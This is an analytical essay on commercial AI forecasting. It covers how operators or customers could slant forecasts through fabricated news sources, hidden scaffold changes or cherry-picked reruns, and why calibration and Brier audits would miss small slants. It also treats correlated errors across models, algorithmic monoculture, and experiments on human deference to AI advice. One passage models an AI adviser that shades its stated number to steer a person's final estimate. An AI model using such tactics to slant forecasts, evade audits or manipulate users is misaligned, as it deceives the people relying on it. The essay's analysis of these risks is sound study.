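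Readers are more likely to catch false news than a secret change to the scaffold, because the false article may appear among the cited sources. But spending one minute on each of the 212 sources that Alexander's forecast cited would take over three and a half hours. Having a model check the sources doesn't solve the problem, because the models that Zhang and Stadie tested recognised the fabrications but also called nearly half of the genuine news fabricated. The strongest protection they tried discarded 39% of the genuine news, and it isn't fully available to systems that search the open web.

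### Wording the question and choosing what to publish

Alexander describes his question once as being about colds and once as being about respiratory infections, which also include flu and COVID-19. The two rates could move quite differently. The human superforecaster gave a range because the wording was ambiguous in a way that affected the answer. Since the country doesn't routinely count colds, someone would also have to choose a measure. If they chose doctor visits, the recorded rate could halve because people had stopped seeing a doctor for a cold.

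So the person who words the question can change the answer without altering the AI system. Readers can easily see this influence if the customer publishes the exact question, but it is harder for them to see which other questions the customer asked and left out. FutureSearch's system suggested that Alexander could also ask about a 25% reduction by 2035. A campaigner could buy forecasts for ten such targets and publish only the most encouraging forecast.

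Even if no one has rigged the system, a customer can get a distorted forecast by asking the same question repeatedly and choosing among the answers. Suppose repeated runs average 7%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The highest of 20 runs will then be almost 11% on average. Alexander's forecast cost $8, so 20 runs at that price would cost $160. The customer could publish the highest result with its real sources and reasoning, and only the seller could see that there were 19 others.

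### Why an accuracy check can miss a slanted forecast

Suppose the right probability is 7% and someone announces a slanted forecast of 14%. The slanted forecast gets a better Brier score than the right one if the event happens (0.7396 against 0.8649) and a worse score if it doesn't (0.0196 against 0.0049). The second result is much more likely, so the slant worsens the score on average, but only by (0.14 − 0.07)² = 0.0049 per question.

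An auditor has to distinguish that small loss of accuracy from luck. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.0357 from one question to the next, so over *n* independent questions the standard error of the average difference is 0.0357/√*n*. The expected difference of 0.0049 equals two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously, when *n* is about 210. The forecasts on all 210 questions must have the same slant, and the auditor has to know what the honest forecast would have been for each. Even then, the observed difference would fall below the threshold by chance about half the time.

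Checking calibration is faster, and the auditor doesn't need the honest forecasts to do it. If events with an announced chance of 14% happen only 7% of the time, about 100 questions are enough to make the gap two standard errors. A bigger slant, such as always announcing 50% instead of 7%, would show up after about six questions.

But someone who wanted to influence a decision might need to slant only a few forecasts. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes FutureSearch's benchmark of 1,515 yes-or-no questions about past events. If someone slanted five of the forecasts from 7% to 14%, the average Brier score would worsen by about 0.000016, far too little to detect. The operator could also answer every test question honestly and slant only the answer to a customer's question about next month's election. FutureSearch both created this test and sells the forecasts, and Epoch AI takes the results from FutureSearch's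 own page.

Comparing rival forecasts is a better way to catch a slanted number, and it doesn't require waiting until 2040. If FutureSearch had announced 14%, that would have looked odd the same day next to Preseen's 8.8% and the human's 5–10%. This method wouldn't catch a slant of one or two points, because honest forecasters differ by that much. It also depends on rival systems making their errors independently, which a comparison across AI models can test.

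Asking related questions can also help detect interference. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, the chance that infections halve by 2040 can't be lower than the chance that they halve by 2035. An operator who changed only the 2040 answer might make it inconsistent with the others. But language models often give inconsistent probabilities without anyone interfering, so an inconsistency is only a reason to look closer. An operator who changed the underlying assumptions, such as the chance that people will use a nasal spray, could also shift all the answers together without making them inconsistent.

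### Who buys forecasts, and what they gain

Aaron Rosenberg, whose firm led Mantic's $25 million funding round in September 2026, told Reuters that hedge funds and trading firms were particularly eager for Mantic's forecasts and that some companies and government agencies had already integrated its system into their work. Mantic declined to name its customers. Besides its work for the British government, Mantic provides a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in that company's industry, The Straits Times reported. Mantic has also suggested using its system to predict competitors' moves, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025).

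A trader has a strong reason to keep a good forecast secret, because it is valuable when other people don't have it. Before Colombia's 2026 presidential election, Mantic gave Abelardo De La Espriella about a 40% chance of winning, while the consensus in the Metaculus Cup was roughly 30%. At a price matching that consensus, a bet that pays $1 if he wins would cost 30 cents. If 40% is right, the bet is worth 40 cents, so the buyer can expect a 10-cent profit. Once everyone sees and believes the 40% forecast, the price rises to 40 cents and the profit disappears.

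LSEG's *Global Macro Forecasts fact sheet* offers hedge funds, pension funds and state-owned sovereign wealth funds a similar advantage. It advertises updates that let investors "re-position ahead of macroeconomic releases", such as official inflation figures.

Outsiders might never learn that a fund had an unusually good forecaster. Schwarz once spoke with a hedge fund that tried to judge, within 300 seconds of breaking news, whether Bitcoin's price was about to swing. He doubts that anyone could have spotted this by watching the market. People on the other side of such trades lose money without knowing why. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon, leaving little profit for small investors who can't afford them.

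Forecasts can also give companies and governments an advantage over the public. A company that expects a new regulation can start lobbying months before the people the regulation would protect have heard of it. A minister can cite a confidential forecast to justify a policy, and Parliament can't ask how the supplier worded the question or which sources the system read. Neither advantage is new, since rich companies have long employed analysts and ministers have long relied on secret intelligence. AI forecasts could even reduce these advantages if ordinary people could buy equally good ones.

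### Does competition solve the problem?

Ordinary people can already buy good AI forecasts cheaply. FutureSearch gives new users $20 of free credit and sells plans at $20 and $99 a month. Schwarz says a forecast from the best available system typically costs one or two dollars, less than Alexander paid. A journalist who doubts a minister's published figure could therefore afford several independent estimates.

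Buyers also have a choice of suppliers. In late August 2026, the bots laertes, cassi and manticAI were all in the top five of the Metaculus Cup (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). General models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialised forecasters in November, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. This is strong evidence against the claim that a few scaffold owners control accurate forecasting. If one of them doubled the probability in an important public forecast, its competitors could expose it within minutes, and its reputation could suffer.

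The same trend could give the model makers more control, though. If general models catch up completely, customers will have less reason to pay for a scaffold, and the handful of companies that train the largest models will sell forecasts directly. Schwarz himself thinks "the future belongs to the frontier labs". He says he can't discuss what they are doing with forecasting because he has signed confidentiality agreements with a few of them.

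A six-month lag hardly matters for a forecast about colds in 2040, but a trader with a six-month lead can profit from an election before the public has an equally good system. FutureSearch's public prices don't show what hedge funds and governments get from other suppliers, which the Hindustan Times assumes charge more. Competitors can also check a forecast only if they know about it. They could quickly challenge a published forecast of 14%, but not one that a supplier gives privately to one minister. Nor can they tell the public about a good forecast that its buyer keeps secret.

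## A test of whether different AI models make the same forecasting errors

Comparing forecasts from competing companies can expose an error only if their systems make different mistakes. When they do, an average of the forecasts is also often more accurate than a single one. If all the systems make the same mistake, three matching forecasts are little more reliable than one. This condition, called epistemic monoculture, can arise because everyone uses one source or because seemingly separate sources make the same errors.

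In 2026 Theodor Spiro reported that models from three leading companies made closely correlated forecasting errors. The correlation is partly a result of how Spiro measured error. Researchers who have compared newer models in other ways still find that most resemble each other, though a few differ enough to be useful.

### Why averaging helps only when errors differ

Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 60% and 80%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The average of their forecasts, 70%, scores 0.09, which is better by 0.01. That gain equals the average squared distance of the two forecasts from 70%. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general rule that an averaged forecast beats its members' average score by this amount, so the gain grows with their disagreement. Two forecasters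 who both said 70% would gain nothing from averaging. The averaged forecast can still score worse than the best member, as it does here.

Over many questions, what matters is the correlation between the forecasters' errors. If *n* forecasters have equally variable errors, and the errors of each pair have correlation *r*, then averaging them reduces the variance as much as averaging this many independent forecasters would:

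*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Three forecasters count as about 2.1 independent sources if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, and about 1.2 if the correlation is 0.77. Adding more forecasters soon stops helping, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 5 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. The formula also doesn't account for any bias the forecasters share. If all their probabilities are ten percentage points too high, the average will be too.

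Shared errors were a problem before language models were used for forecasting. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined forecasts of COVID-19 cases that research teams sent to a US government hub between 2020 and 2022. Errors were often correlated above 0.95 within a family of similar models, but much more weakly or even negatively between families, so the many teams provided only a few distinct opinions.

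### Spiro's comparison of three models

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, collected 568 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus had resolved between January 2019 and December 2025, each with forecasts from at least 20 people. Spiro then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a probability for each question. Each model received the question and its background description, had no search tool, and had to answer with only a number.

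Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a forecast of 70% has an error of −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it doesn't. The correlation between the errors of GPT-4o and Claude was 0.82, and the correlations for the other two pairs were 0.75 and 0.74. Spiro concludes from the mean of 0.77 that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise", worth about 1.3 independent sources. But the formula for the number of independent sources gives 1.2 for three models, and 1.3 is the limit as the number of models grows.

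Most of the questions were old, so the models may have learned some outcomes during training. Spiro therefore repeated the analysis without the 154 questions on which all three models were right and more than 95% confident. The mean correlation was almost unchanged, at 0.78.

| Forecaster | Brier score, all 568 questions | Brier score, 414 unflagged questions | Average error, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
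| GPT-4o | 0.183 | 0.242 | +0.118 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.161 | 0.212 | +0.071 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.182 | 0.248 | +0.140 |
| Metaculus crowd | 0.084 | 0.100 | not reported |

On the unflagged questions, GPT-4o and Gemini did hardly better than the Brier score of 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. The filter makes them look weaker than they are, because it also removes easy questions that they got right legitimately. Even so, the best model's Brier score was about twice the crowd's (lower is better).

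### Shared bias or shared uncertainty?

Two forecasters' errors can be perfectly correlated even when neither forecaster is biased. Suppose both give every event a 50% chance, and half of the events happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but each has an error of −0.5 when an event happens and +0.5 when it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of 1. Two ideal forecasters who always give the best possible probability would also have identical errors, because they face the same unpredictable outcomes.

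If *q* is the best probability that anyone could have given, *p* the forecast and *o* the outcome, the error has two parts:

*p* − *o* = (*p* − *q*) + (*q* − *o*)

The first part, *p* − *q*, is the forecaster's own mistake. The rest is luck, which is the same for everyone who answers the question, so a correlation between total errors mixes any shared mistakes with this shared luck.

To separate them, a researcher would compare each model's forecast with *q* instead of with the outcome. Nobody can observe *q*, but an accurate crowd's forecast is a reasonable substitute. The researcher would subtract the crowd's forecast from each model's and check whether the differences are correlated. Spiro had crowd forecasts for all 568 questions but doesn't report this test, or the correlation between the models' errors and the crowd's. As a human benchmark, Spiro cites earlier research by Mannes and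 colleagues, who reported correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people's errors. This is a poor control for the three models because those people answered different questions with different information.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much of the correlation between the models' errors is due to luck. The variance of a model's errors is its Brier score minus the square of its average error, and it averages about 0.162 across the three models. If the crowd's forecasts were the best possible, luck would account for 0.084 of that variance. The models' errors would then have a correlation of about 0.52 even if their departures from the crowd were uncorrelated. For the total correlation to reach 0.77, those departures would need a correlation of about 0.53, and three sources with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.5 independent sources.

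This estimate could be too low or too high. The crowd was surely imperfect, so luck accounts for less than 0.084 and the models' own mistakes are more alike than 0.53 suggests. But unlike the models, the crowd could read the news. Some of the models' shared error came from not knowing about the same events, which a search tool might have fixed. A fairer test would give the models and the people the same articles.

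The last column of the table gives the better evidence for a shared bias. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points. With 568 independent questions, luck would typically move such an average by less than two points. Spiro's headline correlation doesn't reflect this bias, because a correlation ignores the average level of the errors.

### Did the models influence human forecasters?

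Shared errors do more damage if people adopt them. Spiro looked for evidence of people doing so in 179 questions that were open on Metaculus when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November with its first after 1 February 2023 to see whether it had moved towards the answer that language models later gave. The crowd's forecasts had moved slightly in that direction (*r* = 0.20, *p* = 0.007).

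However, both the crowd and the models could have been moving towards the truth. When Spiro accounted for the eventual outcome, little of the effect remained. If the models' forecast was ten points above the crowd's, the crowd moved an extra 0.23 points towards it, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.73 points (*p* = 0.36).

The study was too small to settle the matter, with only a 23% chance of detecting the effect if it was as large as the estimate. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would make the test reliable, but the same power calculation gives about 1,300 for the usual target of an 80% chance of detection. The timing also made an effect harder to detect, because few people can have been using ChatGPT to forecast within two or three months of its launch, and those who were had an older model than any that Spiro tested. Metaculus publishes a median, which would hardly move if a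 handful of people copied a chatbot. The forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. Experiments that give some people an AI prediction and withhold it from others test deference more directly.

In the last comparison, Spiro sorted 259 of the questions into five categories, such as geopolitics and health, and tested whether people and models were biased in the same ones. The correlation between human and model bias across categories was 0.87 for questions resolved before ChatGPT's launch and −0.28 for later questions. Spiro infers that the models learned human biases from their training data, and warns that AI could now reinforce people's mistakes that a disagreeing colleague might have corrected.

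The inference is plausible, but five data points are too few to support it. The earlier correlation narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.053), and the change between the periods could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.92). Much of the resemblance comes from technology, where people and models both overestimated by 25 points on average. That category had only 16 early questions, and without it the correlation falls to about 0.55. Shared luck is a problem here too, since a few surprising failures of new technology would make people and models look equally over-optimistic.

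### Newer models and mixed teams

Spiro's models are old, and current AI forecasters can search the news and roughly match superforecasters. But repeating the calculation with better models could mislead, because as forecasters approach the best possible probability, their own mistakes shrink and luck makes up more of their total error. The correlation between their errors then rises towards 1 even if they share no bias.

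Multiple-choice questions avoid part of this difficulty. When there are several wrong answers, two models can both be wrong without choosing the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agree substantially even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly known connection. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions.

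In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. These questions test knowledge, and they may include tempting wrong answers that a question about next year's election wouldn't. But the results show that models from different companies can share misconceptions.

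Aitchison and colleagues, who work for Mantic, studied newer models on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. They measured the distance between the models' probabilities, so luck in how events turned out did not affect the result. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while Grok 4 and a model that Mantic had trained specially for forecasting were further away. Close forecasts don't necessarily mean shared errors, because models can also agree when they are all right.

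Aitchison and colleagues then tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models. They scored the results so that answering 50% gets 0 points and perfect foresight gets 100. The best combination used two forecasts from Mantic's model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Replacing Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, although it came only third when the models forecast alone. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could substitute for the other. The researchers chose and scored the best combination on the same 113 questions, and they give no confidence intervals, so another set of questions might well produce a different best combination.

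Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used far more data. They sorted 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups that had answered the same questions, and tested whether two weaker models could together match the strongest in their group. In 11 groups, at least one pair could. But a customer has to choose a pair in advance, and only 28% of the 1,121 pairs matched the strongest model, even when the researchers used past results to set each model's weight. With a simple average, 6% did. Adding a third model helped slightly in some groups, but adding a fourth or fifth didn't help further.

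Simple averaging also failed in a test on start-up companies. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked new ventures more accurately on its own than the top three models combined, all 20 models combined, or Gemini combined with the best human expert. Weak models can reduce a team's accuracy by more than the diversity of their errors improves it. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), the gains depend on skill as well as diversity. It also cites evidence that discussion improves accuracy when the models are different but not when they are copies of one model, and that giving each model separate evidence keeps them from converging on the same answer.

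One advantage of similarity is that customers can more easily spot a single seller's slanted forecast when honest forecasts are closer to each other.

### How a more accurate shared source can lead to worse decisions

Even an honest source that is better than the alternatives can do harm when everybody uses it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed this with a model of hiring. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that both firms share. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

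For illustration, take three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. An evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The example uses the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings in which each further pair in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely. A firm can then expect a hire of this average value:

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
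|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm is better off using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. So both adopt it and get 1.236 each on average, which is less than the 1.241 they would get if neither did. The algorithm raises the average value of the first hire from 1.43 to 1.47. But the firm that chooses next has to take the algorithm's second choice, worth 1 on average. Its own evaluator would have judged the two remaining candidates independently, and its hire would have been worth 1.05 on average.

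Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such an algorithm exists whenever two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice in either is better on average than the runner-up in the same ranking. This makes a fresh opinion valuable. The other is that a firm choosing second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival then leaves better candidates behind.

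The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. If both firms went back to their own evaluators, each would leave better candidates for the other, so both would do better than if they used the algorithm. With a slightly more accurate algorithm, both firms strictly prefer to use it but still do worse than if neither did.

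Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model. For a model in which an evaluator sees each candidate's value plus a random error, Kleinberg and Raghavan proved both only for three candidates and two common types of error, and they found a case with 15 candidates in which the first condition fails. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard one, sharing a ranking makes no difference. The paradox also disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators. The losses they calculated are small, about 4% in one example and a fall from 0.552 to 0.551 in another with three firms.

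The result applies to AI forecasters only where users compete for limited options. If two foundations that each fund one vaccine project rely on the same forecaster, one funds the project it ranks first and the other funds the project it ranks second, and a good project that the forecaster underrated gets nothing. The result doesn't apply to two towns preparing for the same flood, since neither uses up the other's options and both should act on the best forecast they can get.

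*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that the damage is limited, because with any number of firms and sources of advice, the total value of the hires is at least half of what the best choice of sources would achieve. (This is Robert Kleinberg, while the 2021 paper was by Jon.) The result assumes, roughly, that every source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If a source is biased enough to break that assumption, there is no such limit. Even when the assumption holds, up to half the value could be lost in the worst case, though typical losses may be far smaller.

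Raghavan himself now thinks critics have exaggerated the problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that people's errors are correlated too, so replacing people with one algorithm loses less independence than the 2021 model assumes. A firm also has a reason to look for other information, because it can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks.

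They also simulated hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates. Firms did worst when they all shared one ordinary algorithm, better when they used separate algorithms, and best when they all shared one ranking that averaged the separate algorithms' estimates. The shared average did best because every decision drew on all the information. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone would pay to build and maintain so many algorithms just to combine them. If someone combined forecasts this way, the most accurate arrangement could also be the most concentrated, with one operator deciding how much weight each source gets.

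Perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that it discourages experiment. Someone who always picks the option that looks best today learns nothing about the others. If every foundation follows the same forecaster, a project that the forecaster wrongly gives a 5% chance of success will never get funding, and no result will show that the forecast was wrong.

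## Experiments on how people treat AI predictions

Errors that AI forecasters have in common do little harm if people ignore the forecasts. In experiments, people usually give AI advice a lot of weight, even when it is bad. But few of the experiments involve forecasts of world events, and they provide little evidence about how people's own judgement changes once the AI is no longer available.

### Forecasting with a good or a biased assistant

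For *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people in November 2023 to forecast six numbers for the end of December. These included the dollar's price in roubles, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea that month, and the Bitcoin network's hash rate, a measure of its computing power.

Every participant could consult a chatbot and had to send it at least one message. Some got GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster, starting from base rates and stating its uncertainty. Others got the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group got an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast at all. When the researchers asked the two GPT-4 assistants for forecasts directly, the superforecasting assistant's were closer to the correct answer on all six questions. It overestimated the number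 of migrants by 20%, while the overconfident assistant overestimated it by 471%.

Both assistants improved people's forecasts. The table shows forecast error, scaled on each question by the standard deviation of the control group's errors, so lower is better.

| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the hash-rate question | Error of the group's median forecast without the hash-rate question |
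|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Biased | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Control | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

Across all six questions, the good assistant reduced the average error by 24% and the biased one by 28%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39). The hash-rate question distorts this comparison because many people seem to have mistaken the hash rate for Bitcoin's price in dollars, a far smaller number, and those with the biased assistant were less likely to make this mistake. Without that question, the good assistant reduced the error by 41% and the biased one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to drop the question only after seeing the data, so this second comparison should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

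The experiment can't show that the gain from the biased assistant came from people filtering out bad advice. Participants didn't record a forecast before chatting, so there is no way to tell how much the assistant changed their forecasts. They may have gained just by copying its answer. Someone who has no idea how many commercial flights operate on a given day may be wrong by a factor of ten, so copying the biased assistant's answer, which was 46% too high, would still be much better than a blind guess.

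The last column of the table suggests that people absorbed the bias. Individuals with the biased assistant did better than those in the control group, but their median forecast had almost twice the error of the control group's median. In the control group, wild guesses in opposite directions probably cancelled out in the median. The biased assistant seems to have prevented many wild guesses while pushing people in the same direction. This evidence is weak, because the pattern reverses when the hash-rate question is included. Schoenegger and colleagues conclude only that the assistants had no consistent effect on the accuracy of crowds.

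The control group also had a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done without AI. The assistants of 2023 also couldn't search the news. Schoenegger and colleagues add that people might contribute less if AI systems become better than them at most of the skills involved, as happened in chess. People working with chess programs had an advantage from about 1994 to 2004, until their help no longer improved the programs' play. If forecasting goes the same way, a person who adjusts an AI forecast will usually make it worse.

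### How far people move towards AI advice

To measure deference, researchers need a person's forecasts from before and after the advice. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, collected both from 69 people who played an online game about managing a city. When players saw recommendations from two AI systems, they gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight in their final one. If a player first forecast 100 and both systems recommended 130, the final forecast would be about 120. That is a lot of deference, but the sample is small, and the players had good reason to listen because they presumably knew little about the city.

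Most of the paper is a mathematical model of an adviser who knows that people may consult another AI and who can predict that AI's answer. Suppose the adviser wants a person to settle on 100, while a public chatbot gives an answer of 120. If the person averages the two answers, the adviser can say 80 to bring the average to 100. This works equally well whether 100 is the true value or just the number that suits the adviser.

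The trick works less well when the adviser can't tell who will consult the chatbot. Suppose half the people do, and give it as much weight as everything else combined. The adviser's best compromise then leaves those who didn't consult it at 96 and those who did at 108. If everyone consulted it, the adviser could correct for it exactly and bring them all to 100. So a second opinion gives no protection in this model if everybody gets it from the same predictable source. The model assumes that people take each recommendation at face value, but a real person who saw 80 next to 120 might wonder why the two were so far apart.

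Other recent experiments tested how people respond when the AI is wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five of them, with 3,132 people in total. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose details that their AI model almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could ask the AI declined 6% of the time.

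In a later experiment, people with AI were right 10% of the time and had an average confidence of 76, compared with 28% and 30 for people without it. The researchers then offered other participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for "I don't know". Under those rules, it pays to answer only if you are more than 50% sure. People with AI consulted it slightly less than before (4.9 times in six questions, down from 5.4) and were right 17% of the time, but they still declined to answer only 2% of the time. Reminding them of the stakes before every question raised this to 8%, compared with 41% among people without AI. The results were similar whether people asked for the advice or it appeared automatically.

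The participants' trust was more reasonable than these results make it look. Marcoccia and colleagues used bad advice to rule out sensible delegation as an explanation for the deference, but the participants didn't know the advice was bad. Someone who has found chatbots mostly reliable would reasonably expect help with a film question. The near disappearance of "I don't know" is harder to defend. A similar effect in government would be a minister acting at once because a probability is available, when she would otherwise have waited for more information. But ten-cent film questions are poor evidence of how a minister would behave.

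In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting AI answers with minimal scrutiny. They gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. Some people could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). When the chatbot was wrong, people's accuracy fell to about 31% (PsyPost, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*). People who trusted technology more were more likely to accept the wrong answers. Those who enjoy thinking hard, or who are good at unfamiliar problems, caught more of the errors.

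These differences matter because the people who would use AI forecasts in a finance ministry or a hedge fund are presumably better than average at catching errors. But even careful users have less evidence to work with when they doubt a forecast of next year's election, because they can't check it in a minute as anyone can check a puzzle.

### What happens to skill after the AI is gone

People who rely on an AI forecaster can stop at any time, as long as they can still forecast without it. To test directly for skill loss, researchers could measure people's unaided accuracy, give half of them an AI forecaster for several months, then take it away and measure everyone again. None of the experiments described so far did this, so they can't show whether relying on AI forecasts makes people worse at forecasting.

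*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports a gain in a short test of this kind on a medical task. Three hundred novices looked at images of white blood cells and judged the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They trained with feedback, then practised with an AI system that showed its prediction after each of their judgements, and finally took a test without the AI.

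The AI was right 94% of the time, and different groups saw its predictions in different forms. One group saw only its verdicts. Another saw well-calibrated probabilities, most of which were close to 0% or 100% because the AI was rarely wrong. The rest saw less extreme probabilities, which understated how reliable the AI was.

The people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, while the other groups' calibration hardly changed. In the first group, calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, roughly equivalent to probabilities being off by 20 percentage points instead of 25. This error is the average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and how often they turned out to be right, and is one component of the Brier score. After brief practice with the AI, all three groups were about three or four percentage points better at telling the two kinds of cell apart.

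The novices were much too confident at first, and they apparently learned from the cautious display to be less confident in general. People learned most from the display that described the AI least accurately, which complicates the idea that an operator harms people by showing them anything other than its best estimate. This is a reason to adjust numbers in a lesson, but someone using a forecast to make a decision is better off with the best estimate.

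AI can also make people more overconfident. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which working with an AI persistently moved people's confidence towards the AI's average confidence. This worsened calibration among the majority of people, who had started out overconfident. An AI that forecasts wars and elections might do less of this harm, because a calibrated forecast of an uncertain event is often far from 0% or 100%. That is a guess about individuals, though, and a short experiment can't measure how an institution loses skill over years.

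### Two boxes and a sure dollar

In all these experiments, people received information from an AI. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, instead tested whether people change their behaviour merely because they believe an AI has predicted it. Their four studies had 1,305 participants and used a version of Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969.

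A participant sees two boxes. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI system has predicted that she will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that she will take both. She doesn't know the prediction, and she knows that nothing she does now can change what is in the box. Her possible winnings are:

| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
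| She takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Whatever the AI predicted, she gets a dollar more by taking both. Anyone who takes only Box B gives up a sure dollar.

In Study 1, with 200 people, 41% gave up the dollar when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel decided what went into Box B.

Study 2 tested whether a conversation with the AI would strengthen the effect in a sample of 601 people. Some participants first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot that asked about their purchases and their attitude to luck, then said it knew what they would do next. Of these, 42% gave up the dollar, compared with 45% of those who only read that an AI had predicted their choice, so the conversation did not strengthen the effect. With a random generator, 15.3% gave up the dollar.

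Naito and Shirado combined the two studies and found that the AI raised the odds of giving up the dollar by a factor of 3.39 (95% interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who didn't. The share of people who gave up the dollar rose by less, from about 18% without the AI to 43% with it. The published counts give a factor of about 2 in Study 1 and 4.3 in Study 2, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 28. The effect looks real, but its size is less certain than the interval suggests.

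The paper reports that the AI cut people's earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%. Both figures follow from the 43% of participants who gave up the dollar by taking only Box B. If the AI always predicts "only Box B", they get $3 instead of $4, which is 25% less for them and an average loss of 10.7% across all participants. If it always predicts "both boxes", they get nothing instead of $1, an average loss of 42.9%. These are losses only because the AI in the experiment didn't predict anything. With an accurate predictor, the people who took only Box B would have earned more than by taking both.

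In Study 3, 303 people read stories instead of choosing between boxes. In one story, a company that interviewed you has already decided whether to make you an offer. It makes the offer only if its AI predicted that you wouldn't interview elsewhere. Another firm now invites you to an interview. Declining can't affect the offer, just as leaving Box A can't fill Box B. Across three such stories, people gave up the equivalent of the dollar 10.6% of the time when nobody had made a prediction, 26.7% when an AI had, and 36.6% when a human expert had.

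Human experts therefore had a larger effect than AI, and some participants said they objected to an AI making such judgements at all. People seem to respond to anyone they think can predict them. But one AI system could make personal predictions about millions of people, far more than a human expert could assess.

### Can an AI's predictions become more accurate without the AI improving?

In Study 4, 201 people made the choice five times and saw the result after each round. The AI predicted "only Box B" every time for one group and "both boxes" every time for the other. Its predictions matched people's choices 50.7% of the time in the first round and 59.2% in the last, although the AI did not learn between rounds. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

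Ordinary learning explains most of this result. When the AI always predicted "both boxes", Box B was empty every time. By the last round only 30.6% of people still took Box B alone, so the prediction was right for about 69% of them. They would have learned the same thing if the box had always been empty for some other reason. In the other group, Box B always held $3 and people's choices hardly changed, so the AI was still right only about half the time.

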